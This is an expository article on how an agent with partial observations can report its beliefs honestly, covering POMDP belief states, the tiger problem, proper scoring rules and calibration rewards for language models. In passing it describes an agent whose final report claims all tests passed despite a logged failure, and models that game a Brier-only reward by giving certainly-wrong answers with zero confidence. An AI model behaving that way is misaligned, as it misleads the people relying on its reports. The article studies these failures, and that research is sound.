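# Honest reporting under partial observability: what an agent believes and what it asserts

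## Hidden states, belief states and reports

Honest reporting under partial observability is the problem of what an agent should say about things it has not observed. A robot can know that it is in the north-east corner of a floor without knowing which floor it is on. A software agent can finish changing a program without having run the tests, so it doesn't know whether they would pass. Either agent may assign a probability to the missing fact, and a person may ask about it and act on the answer. The problem is partly conceptual (what would count as an honest answer) and partly practical (whether anyone can train a machine to give such answers and check that it does).

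The account of belief used here comes from decision theory and control theory, which since the 1960s have described how an agent should keep track of a state it cannot see and act on what it has learned. The account of honesty comes from philosophy and AI safety research, which usually define it as agreement between what an agent says and what it believes. Truthfulness, by contrast, is agreement between what the agent says and how the world is. Writers on honesty mostly treat belief as a yes-or-no matter, whereas decision theory treats it as a matter of degree, and this difference causes much of the difficulty in combining the two accounts.

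### The model

The standard model of acting on incomplete observations is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP has six parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the agent;
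- Ω, the set of observations the agent can receive;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o when action a has led to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s.

The agent sees only the observation o, so the state s is called the hidden state. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward over time. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

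An agent could choose each action by consulting its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. But the history has no upper limit, and the size of a rule that covers every possible history grows exponentially with its length, as *Partially Observable Decision Processes*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, points out. The belief state replaces the history with something of fixed size. It is a probability distribution b over states, where b(s) is the probability of state s given the history. When the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

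b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over every possible previous state s. It weights each by its old probability, b(s), and by the chance that the action led from s to s′, so the bracket holds the probability of s′ before the agent observes o. O(s′, a, o) then weights that probability by how likely the observation is if the world is now in s′. The divisor, Pr(o | a, b), is the probability of observing o given the action and the old belief. It is the same for every s′ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

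Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a robot in a row of four squares. The robot can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look alike. It starts with probability 1/3 on each of these three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot now has a fairly good idea of where it is, even though the squares it has observed all look alike.

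### Why the belief state is enough for choosing actions

The central result goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). According to Bowyer's *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021), Åström derived the recursive update and showed that the best control depends on the observations only through the state probabilities computed from them. A problem with hidden states is therefore equivalent to a fully observable one whose states are probability distributions over the original states. Bowyer believes this was the first appearance of what researchers now call belief space. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the belief state as a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that once the agent has computed it correctly, no further data about the past would tell it more about the present state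 or increase its expected reward.

An agent can forget its history without losing expected reward, as long as it keeps its belief b, the probability it assigns to each hidden state. By the Markov property, any plan for the future, including one that branches on later observations, has an expected reward V(s) from state s that does not depend on what happened before. The agent does not know s, so it values the plan at Σₛ b(s) V(s). History affects this sum only through b, so two histories that lead to the same belief give every plan the same value.

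Kaelbling and colleagues reject the single most probable state as a summary because it doesn't show whether the agent is lost and should ask for directions or look for a landmark. MIT's *Partially observable MDPs* (2026), a set of lecture slides, lists acting on the most likely state as a "very simple (bad) approximation" for the same reason. This matters for honesty too, since an agent that reports only its best guess leaves out how uncertain it is, which a careful decision-maker would want to know.

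The theorem assumes that the agent has the correct T and O and can carry out the calculations. The second assumption is demanding, at least for planning. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which applies the formalism to agents built on language models, notes that finding an exactly optimal policy is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) for a finite number of steps and undecidable for an infinite number.

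### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the theory with a small example. An agent stands before two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward, and each arrangement has probability 0.5 at the start. The agent can open a door or listen. It scores 10 for opening the safe door, -100 for opening the tiger's door and -1 for listening. Listening correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger is placed behind one of the doors at random.

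With two states, the belief state comes down to one number, the probability p that the tiger is on the left. At p = 0.5 opening either door is worth (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45, so the agent does better to pay 1 and listen. Suppose it hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum in the update formula is just the old belief, and

p′ = (0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

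A second "left" gives

p″ = (0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

Opening the right-hand door gives a reward of 10 with probability p and −100 otherwise, so its expected reward is 110p − 100. This is −6.5 after one "left" and about +6.7 after two. According to the MIT slides, an agent with a single action remaining should open the right-hand door if p is above 0.9, open the left-hand door if p is below 0.1, and listen if p is in between. At p = 0.85 the agent's best guess is right 17 times out of 20, but opening a door would still be a mistake. With three actions remaining, the best plan from p = 0.5 is to listen twice and open a door only if the two signals agree. This plan has an expected reward of about +2.7.

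Kaelbling and colleagues found that, over an unlimited run and starting from complete uncertainty, the agent's best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. A "left" and a "right" cancel, so the histories left, right, left, left and left, left both give a 0.97 probability that the tiger is on the left. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five.

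An agent could follow this policy by tracking only the running difference between "lefts" and "rights". *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that a summary suffices if it yields the same probabilities for the present state as the full history does, and this difference meets that condition. The agent would act optimally without storing the number 0.97, and anyone who wanted to know its confidence would have to calculate it from the difference. Acting well under uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a probability ready to report, and the same problem arises with trained networks.

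### Adding a report

Suppose each of the agent's actions now consists of a physical action and a report m, such as "the tiger is on the left", "left, with probability 0.97" or "I don't know". Suppose also that the report affects neither where the tiger is nor what the agent hears, so T and O do not depend on m. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) describes a model with actions of this kind, which it calls prediction actions. In the simplest form, there is one prediction action for each state, and the agent earns a reward if and only if it names the true state.

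Because m drops out of the update formula, an agent that assigns probability 0.97 to the tiger being on the left still does so after saying "right". Whether its belief affects what it says depends entirely on R. If R ignores reports, they all have the same expected reward, so saying "right" at 0.97 is as good a policy as saying "left". If R gives a reward of 1 for naming the tiger's true side, then at 0.97 the expected reward is 0.97 for "left" and 0.03 for "right", and the agent says "left". If R gives a reward of 1 for the word "left" wherever the tiger is, the agent says "left" even after hearing two growls from the right. In all three cases, the agent's beliefs are correct given what it has heard, and its policy is optimal.

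The standard formalism rewards acts and does not require a report to match the belief behind it. Åström's theorem does not add that requirement. It shows that b is all the agent needs to choose a report, just as b is all it needs to choose a door, and an agent can use its belief to choose a report that hides that belief. The requirement is also hard to add as a reward, because R depends only on the state and the action. A designer can reward a report for matching the world, but can directly reward it for matching the agent's belief only by first making the belief part of the state. That may be impossible for a trained system. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually have no direct access to the system's beliefs. Developers can still reward accuracy in a way that makes honesty the best policy, which is the idea behind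 scoring rules for probabilities.

The other way to get honest reports is to make dishonest ones impossible. *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) models a search-and-rescue robot that keeps a human operator informed while it works. At each step the robot may send one piece of information, together with the probability its belief state assigns to it. The robot chooses what to send according to how the operator scores the information, but it cannot misreport the probability. The model thus assumes honesty, which is reasonable if an engineer connects the belief state directly to the transmitter, but a language model has no such connection between what it believes and what it asserts.

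### Error, dishonesty and untruth

A mismatch between the world and an agent's belief is an error, one between its belief and its report is dishonesty, and one between the world and its report is an untruth. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system undeluded if it believes only what is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only, or almost only, what is true. The table shows the possible cases when the tiger is on the left and the agent has a yes-or-no belief.

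| Agent believes | Agent reports | World and belief | Belief and report | World and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | match | match | match |
| right | right | error | match | untruth |
| left | right | match | dishonesty | untruth |
| right | left | error | dishonesty | match |

If a system's beliefs are true and it reports them honestly, its statements are true, so every false statement involves a false belief or dishonesty. But a true statement can also involve both. In the last row, an agent with a false belief tries to say the opposite of what it believes and ends up telling the truth, so checking its statement against the world would reveal neither the false belief nor the dishonesty.

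Friedl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error using the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen to call offside. In the first case, the referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time but are wrong on this occasion. The call is honest but false, and nobody in that position could have done better. In the second case, the linesmen are perfect, but the referee believes they have taken bribes, discounts an accurate report and makes a false call. That call is also honest, but the fault lies in the referee's own model of the situation. Both kinds of error can occur in the tiger problem. An agent that hears two "lefts" will find the tiger on the right about 3% of the time, through no fault of its own. An agent that wrongly takes its hearing to be 65% accurate will hear the same two growls and assign a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.97 to the tiger being on the left, and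 it can honestly report 0.78.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and whose observations settle the question. In the tiger problem, no finite number of growls settles where the tiger is. An agent there can't be expected to give a true answer every time, but it can always give an honest one, which is why it is reasonable to ask for honesty from an agent with partial observations.

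Honesty is harder to check than accuracy because it requires knowing what the agent believed. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, imagine an agent whose log records a failed test and whose final report claims that all tests passed. The log proves the report false, but they hold that the verdict on the agent's honesty must stay inconclusive without evidence of what it judged to be true when it reported. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further and calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model believes. Some definitions also require evidence of intention. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, counts a statement as a lie only if it differs from the speaker's belief and the speaker intends the hearer to accept it.

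All of these definitions compare a statement with a belief as if both were sentences. But a belief can be a probability, and it is not obvious what it means for "the tiger is on the left" to agree with a belief of 0.85. Xiao and colleagues deliberately avoid the question by counting only conflicts over propositions that the agent plainly affirms or denies, and leaving out differences in confidence. Friedl and colleagues list several things a questioner might be asking for, including the agent's probabilities, the expected value of a quantity, and a best guess. They choose the best guess, so an answer is honest if the agent thinks no other answer is more probable, and "left" is equally honest whether the agent gives it a probability of 0.51 or 0.97.

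There are four main views of what an agent should report given its beliefs, and they differ on what the agent that has heard one growl from the left should say. If honesty means reporting one's probabilities, the agent must say that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. If honesty depends on what one may assert, the agent can simply say "left", provided that a best guess is enough or that 0.85 meets the view's threshold. If honesty depends on what the listener comes to believe, the agent must choose words that give this particular listener an accurate belief, so it can't just say "left" to someone who would take that as certain. If a report is an action like any other, the agent should say whatever has the highest expected value. An agent that shares its listener's interests would then avoid saying "left" if that would send the listener through the right-hand door, at an average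 loss of 6.5.

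## The view that honesty is reporting one's probabilities

The most direct way for an agent with degrees of belief to be honest is to state those degrees. On this view, an honest report is the full belief state b or, for a narrower question, the probability that b assigns to the answer. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard one growl from the left would report "left, with probability 0.85".

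The best argument for the view starts from Åström's result that the belief state is all an agent needs for choosing actions, and extends it to listeners. An agent that reports b passes on everything it has learned about the present state, and the listener can combine it with payoffs the agent knows nothing about. Suppose two people each have one action left and both hear "0.85". The first faces the original payoffs and should leave the right-hand door shut, because opening it is worth −6.5 on average. The second would lose only 10 to the tiger, so opening the same door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 7. The same report is enough for both, whereas an agent choosing between "left" and "I don't know" would have to guess whose payoffs mattered. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, make the same point about forecasts. If stated probabilities match the frequencies of events,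 any decision-maker can use them as given and pick the action with the best expected payoff.

The view also requires no threshold for how probable a claim must be before an agent may assert it, and it provides a way to reward honesty without examining the agent's internal states.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and the actual outcome and returns a score. Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let x be 1 if the tiger is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. An agent that reports probability q for "left" loses (x − q)². If it believes "left" with probability b, its expected loss is

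b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q² = (q − b)² + b(1 − b).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report. The first is zero at q = b and positive everywhere else, so the agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting exactly what it believes. At b = 0.85, the expected loss is 0.1275 for reporting 0.85, 0.15 for reporting certainty and 0.25 for reporting 0.5.

The error has to be squared because, if the penalty were the plain distance between q and x, the agent would do better to exaggerate. At b = 0.85, its expected loss would be 0.255 for the honest report and 0.15 for claiming certainty.

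A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. Both depend only on the state and the report, so either can be written as the POMDP's reward function R(s, a). A designer can therefore make reporting b the best policy without seeing b.

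*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a geometric account of how scoring rules reward honest reports. Let G(b) be the expected score of an agent that assigns an event probability b and reports b. For any fixed report q, the expected score plotted against b is a straight line that meets G at b = q. A rule is proper exactly when none of these lines rises above G, since wherever a line did, a false report would have a higher expected score than the honest one. G must then be convex (it curves upwards or is straight), and any convex curve yields a proper rule if the lines touch it from below. For the Brier score, G(b) = −b(1 − b), and the gap between the curve and the line for q is (q − b)², which is the expected score lost by reporting q instead of b.

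### Probability reports in a POMDP

A designer can attach such a reward to the prediction actions described earlier. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* analyses the POMDP with information rewards (POMDP-IR), in which the agent picks an ordinary action and a prediction at every step. Since predictions do not affect the state or the observations, the agent can choose the prediction with the highest immediate expected reward, separately from its ordinary action. If there is a prediction for every probability and the reward is strictly proper, the agent reports its belief. This argument would fail if the report changed what happened next, for example because a listener acted on it.

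The reward also gives the agent a reason to learn more. If its only reward is the negative of the Brier loss, the agent's expected loss in the tiger problem is 0.25 without listening, 0.1275 after listening once and about 0.086 after listening twice.

Another approach is to reward the belief itself, for example by giving the agent more reward when the entropy of b (a measure of how spread out the distribution is) is low. In an ordinary POMDP, the reward depends on the state. Most planning algorithms rely on a value function made of straight pieces, and an entropy reward would not produce one. The ρ-POMDP model avoids this problem by replacing the curved reward with a set of tangent lines.

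The two models are equivalent. Each line in a ρ-POMDP becomes a prediction action in a POMDP-IR, and any plan has the same value in both. In a problem with two states, for example, the lines that touch the negative-entropy curve at 0.3 and 0.7 become prediction actions that earn −0.35 when right and −1.21 when wrong. These rewards are roughly the natural logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3, so the agent is choosing between the reports "0.7" and "0.3" under the logarithmic score. An agent that believes 0.85 has to report 0.7. Each extra line adds another possible report, so with enough lines the agent can report its belief to any desired precision.

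The equivalence assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct given its history. Without that assumption, the difference matters a great deal for honesty. An agent rewarded for low entropy could increase its reward by becoming certain without evidence, while an agent rewarded for its predictions would lose reward by doing so, because that reward depends on the true state.

Ordinary decisions generate scoring rules as well. Chen and Waggoner prove that every decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule. The agent reports a probability, a machine takes whichever decision would be best if the report were correct, and the agent receives the payoff. Judged by the agent's own beliefs, a false report can only lead to an equal or worse decision. With one action left in the tiger problem, the machine would listen on any report between 0.1 and 0.9 and otherwise open a door. This rule is proper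 but not strictly proper, because if the agent believes 0.85, the machine listens and the agent receives −1 whether it reports 0.85 or 0.5. An agent that shares the payoffs of whoever acts on its report therefore has no reason to misreport, but also no reason to be more precise than the decision requires.

### Training language models to state their confidence

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, paying 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing then costs nothing, and any confidence the model states has no effect on its reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model for an answer and a confidence q, and subtracted the Brier loss from the usual reward:

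reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be correct and to state its true chance of being correct. In the tiger problem, "left, 0.85" has an expected reward of 0.7225 and "right, 0.15" has 0.0225.

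Their main experiment resembles a problem of partial observability. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on combining two paragraphs. The model received eight paragraphs per question, which included both, one or neither of the two it needed. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This calibration error was 0.37 after training for correctness alone and 0.03 after RLCR, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). Prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

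On six unfamiliar datasets, the error was 0.21 after RLCR, 0.46 after training for correctness, and 0.40 for the original model. That is a large improvement, but a listener who took the model's numbers at face value on these questions would still be seriously misled.

Training with the Brier loss also requires a large enough reward for correctness. Under the Brier loss alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models trained this way do this. They also show that adding a reward for correctness is not always enough. If the Brier loss counts double, an honest answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p). This is negative when p is between 0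 and one half, so a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns more. Tan and colleagues prove that a proper reward avoids the problem if, at a confidence approaching 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because both earn 0, but doubling the loss violates it because the correct answer then earns −1.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) in their experiments on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

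| Reward during training | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled loss, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Some models began answering "Unknown" with confidence 0. The doubled loss hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to nearly zero on another.

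These answers are a problem for judging honesty by calibration. If the evaluator marks "Unknown" as wrong, a model that answers "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated. But if the model could have given an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, it has left out what the listener wanted to know.

Later work has improved on RLCR's numbers, though not always in a way that fits this view of honesty. Lee and Lee (2026) found in *RL-ARC* that RLCR somewhat reduces accuracy in practice. On mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% with RLCR and 56.9% when trained for correctness alone, and a model based on Llama lost more than seven points. Their method has the model state a second confidence, r, in its reasoning. The reward falls by a multiple of (q − r)² when the answer is correct and by a multiple of r² when it is wrong. This restored most of Qwen's lost accuracy and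 reduced its calibration error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.20 to 0.16.

However, the extra terms make the reward improper. If both multiples are 1, a model whose answer has an 0.85 chance of being correct maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.85 ÷ (1 + 0.85 × 0.15), or about 0.75. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so an incentive to understate may well bring their stated probabilities closer to their accuracy, but it does this by rewarding reports that differ from their beliefs.

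Strictly proper rewards can also push models in different directions, even though the best report is the same under all of them. Tan and colleagues built some that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence and others that do the reverse. With one exception, the trained models leaned towards whichever error their reward punished less. A model that has not fully learned the best policy is evidently sensitive to how heavily each error is punished, so properness alone does not determine what training will produce.

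### Calibration and honesty

All of these experiments measure calibration, which compares reports with the world. They do not test honesty, since an agent can be honest without being calibrated and vice versa.

Suppose an agent in the tiger problem listens once and comes to believe with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, but reports 0.5, as it always does. The tiger is on the left half the time, so the agent is calibrated, but it is dishonest and its reports are useless. A test of calibration alone would not detect this. The Brier score penalizes the agent, giving it an average loss of 0.25, compared with 0.1275 for an honest agent.

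An honest agent can also be badly calibrated. The agent that underrates its own hearing reports 0.78 after two growls from the left, but the tiger is on the left 97% of the time. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who says 0.4 when the true frequency is 0.2 and 0.6 when it is 0.8. Someone who has seen enough of these forecasts can learn to read 0.4 as 0.2. Someone who only wants to know whether rain is more likely than not doesn't need the correction. For most purposes, this forecaster is more useful than a perfectly calibrated one who always says 0.5.

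A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Hu and Wu recount a result that Foster and Vohra published in 1998. Each day, a forecaster must give a probability for an event that an adversary controls, using only past forecasts and outcomes. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule will fail, since the adversary can prevent the event whenever the forecast is above 0.5 and bring it about otherwise. But if the forecaster draws each forecast at random from a well-chosen distribution, and the adversary must act without seeing the draw, the expected calibration error shrinks towards zero over time. The forecaster achieves this by tracking past errors and need not believe any of the forecasts.

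As a comparison for RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate, from a question and the first model's answer, the chance that the answer was correct. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, not far behind RLCR's 0.03. The second network's figures are good estimates of the first model's accuracy, but the first model didn't report them. A single model trained with RLCR might likewise learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong and report its usual success rate for each kind, regardless of what led it to the particular answer.

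The Brier derivation does not rule this out, because it takes the expected loss under the agent's own belief, whereas in training the outcomes come from the data. Training therefore rewards reports that match observed frequencies. If the agent's beliefs are correct, those reports also match its beliefs. If its beliefs are mistaken, training pulls the report towards the observed frequency whether or not the belief changes too, so the report could become more accurate but less honest.

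There is some evidence that the confidences an RLCR-trained model reports do not all come from one distribution. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidences for the distinct answers. Only one answer could be correct, so the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on unfamiliar datasets. The model reasons afresh for each sample, so its beliefs might have changed between samples, but then it is unclear which belief state an honest report would have to match.

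### Risk aversion

Proper scoring rules encourage honest reporting by agents that care only about their average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an investor who pays an analyst 100 × [1 − (forecast − outcome)²] for forecasting whether a project will succeed, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An analyst who believes the probability of success is 0.75 and reports it will receive 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 guarantees 75. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will therefore report 0.5 despite believing 0.75.

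An investor who knows exactly how the analyst values money can adjust the payments to make honesty optimal again. Without that knowledge, the investor could use a payment rule that is proper at every level of risk aversion, but Liu and Saona show that, with two outcomes, such a rule can reveal at most which one the analyst thinks more likely, not its probability, leaving aside reports of complete certainty. The known solution is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Since the only possible results are winning and not winning, every analyst who wants the prize tries to make winning as likely as possible.

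Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so the training objective is not itself risk-averse. The difficulty returns if a trained agent comes to care about something that is not proportional to its score, such as avoiding one very bad result. Scoring also requires someone to learn the outcome, which evaluators of AI systems often cannot do.

### Choosing the question

In its purest form, the view requires the agent to report all of b, which is rarely possible. A software agent that is unsure whether each of 20 tests would pass has a belief state over 2²⁰ combinations of results, so a complete report would contain more than a million probabilities. Damani and colleagues similarly observe that listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical for language models, so they settle for one answer and one number.

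Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers with a confidence for each. This worked well for medical diagnosis from incomplete information. The three confidences together implied a probability that at least one diagnosis was right, and that probability had a calibration error of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to list three diagnoses without a calibration reward. The results were worse on difficult trivia questions with missing paragraphs. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, leaving almost no probability for "none of these", although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The calibration error for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained with RLCR to give a single answer.

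Even an accurate shorter report can mislead. Suppose the software agent is 90% sure that each of two tests would pass, and thinks they depend on the same code, so both would pass or both would fail. It honestly reports 0.9 for each. A listener who treats the tests as independent will put the chance that both pass at 0.81, while the agent puts it at 0.9.

Somebody therefore has to decide which probabilities the agent should report. In a POMDP-IR, the designer decides by creating prediction actions that answer the questions users will ask. If the agent chooses, it can state only what it believes and still give a false impression. An agent that has changed a program without running the tests can honestly report a 0.99 chance that the program will start and say nothing about the tests. Its expected Brier loss would be 0.0099, because the rule scores only stated probabilities.

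## The view that honesty is asserting a best guess or a sufficiently probable claim

People usually answer questions without giving a probability. A colleague who thinks a meeting starts at three will say "three", and a software agent that thinks it has fixed a bug will write "the bug is fixed". Friedl and colleagues define honesty for flat assertions like these, partly because they find honest assertion a clearer idea than honest reporting of probabilities and partly because language models mostly talk this way. The definition must specify when an uncertain agent may honestly assert a claim. It could allow the agent to assert whatever its best guess is, or it could require the claim to be probable enough and have the agent say "I don't know" otherwise.

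### Best guesses

Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, which may differ from the true one. Let Y be the hidden variable in question and o what the agent has observed. The answer y is honest if and only if, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o),

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model. They assume that this model contains the same variables as the world and that the agent is never mistaken about what it has observed. In a POMDP, the honest answer is then the state to which b gives the highest probability, which is the summary that Kaelbling and colleagues rejected as a basis for action.

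The definition suits the football referee, who has to make a call and can't just say "probably offside". Best guesses are also easy to reward. Friedl and colleagues imagine that an infallible video official reviews every decision after the match and that the referee earns a reward for each correct one. The referee's best policy is to make whichever call seems most likely to be right, so rewarding correct calls leads to calls that are honest by this definition, even when some of them are wrong.

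The same paper cites a 2014 result by Claudio Heinrich that no scoring rule elicits the most probable value of a quantity. This result applies to continuous quantities, but not to questions with a finite list of possible answers, such as which door hides the tiger or whether a test would pass. For those questions, a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the answer y an expected score of Pr(Y = y | o), which is highest for the best guess. For a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's exact temperature, each exact value has probability zero, so every answer has the same expected score under this rule. Giving a score of 1 to any answer within half a degree of the truth gives the agent a reason to choose carefully, but its best answer is then the middle of the most probable one-degree interval, which may not be where the probability density peaks.

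A questioner may also want something other than a best guess. Suppose a software agent gives probability 0.6 to no tests failing and 0.4 to five failing. Its best guess is zero failures, but the expected number is two, which the agent is certain is not the actual number. Friedl and colleagues accept that a question about the expected number would need a different definition of honesty. They also mention a reading on which the questioner wants to know whether the agent believes any particular value is correct. An agent at 0.6 might reasonably answer no, but their definition doesn't allow that answer, because every answer has to be a value of the variable.

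This matters most when there are many possible answers. Suppose an agent thinks a bug is in file A with probability 0.40, in file B with probability 0.35 and in file C with probability 0.25. If a user asks where the bug is, the honest answer under the best-guess view is "in file A", although the agent thinks the bug is probably somewhere else. If the user then asks whether the bug is in file A, the agent's best guess is "no", with probability 0.60. The agent has contradicted itself without changing its beliefs, and both answers count as honest under this view.

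In an extreme case, this definition counts a made-up answer as honest. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If the model assigned every date the same probability, each answer was tied for best guess and was therefore honest by this definition.

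### A threshold for speaking

The obvious repair is to let the agent say "I don't know" and to require it to do so unless its best guess is probable enough. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the agent the threshold t and scoring it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t). If the agent's best guess has probability b, the expected score for answering is

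b − (1 − b) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (b − t) ÷ (1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive if b is greater than t and negative if b is less, so the agent should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An agent in the tiger problem that has heard one growl from the left believes "left" with probability 0.85. Saying "left" has an expected score of −0.5, so it should say "I don't know". After a second growl from the left, b is about 0.97 and the expected score is about +0.7, so it should say "left".

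Other papers express the same rule with different scoring. The same group's later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives credit for abstaining instead of penalizing mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) makes both the gain and the loss depend on t.

| Scoring scheme | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Expected gain from answering |
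|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | 0 | −t ÷ (1 − t) | (b − t) ÷ (1 − t) |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | t | 0 | b − t |
| Terven and colleagues | 1 − t | 0 | −t | b − t |

A threshold of at least 0.5 also removes the contradiction about the bug, since a claim and its denial can't both have a probability above 0.5.

The natural way to set the threshold t is by how bad a mistake would be. In the tiger problem with one action left, someone who opens the right-hand door instead of listening gains 11 points if the tiger is on the left and loses 99 if it isn't. The loss is nine times the gain, so t = 0.9. An agent that says "left" only above 0.9 therefore says it exactly when the listener should act on it. For a listener who would lose only 10 to the tiger, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.45, so the agent's best guess is always good enough. The 2026 article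 similarly points out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. It also concedes that users rarely state a threshold, so the agent usually has to guess it.

The threshold rule is closely related to the scoring rules for probabilities. Suppose the agent gives an answer and a confidence q, and a machine draws t at random between 0 and 1 and releases the answer only if q is above t. In the units that Terven and colleagues use, the score averaged over all thresholds is q − q²/2 if the answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. Both are exactly half of c − (q − c)², the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train models to state their confidence. Stating a probability is thus equivalent to stating, for every threshold, whether the agent would assert the answer. A flat assertion gives this information for only one threshold, and helps only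 a listener who knows which one.

### Right-or-wrong grading

If t is 0, a wrong answer costs nothing and any answer with some chance of being right beats "I don't know". This is how most tests of language models work. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its marking guide may rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains invented facts. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models go on making confident false statements even though methods for reducing them exist. (They have a separate explanation for where the errors first come from, which is that a model trained to imitate text will get some facts wrong if they follow no pattern and appear only once in its training data.)

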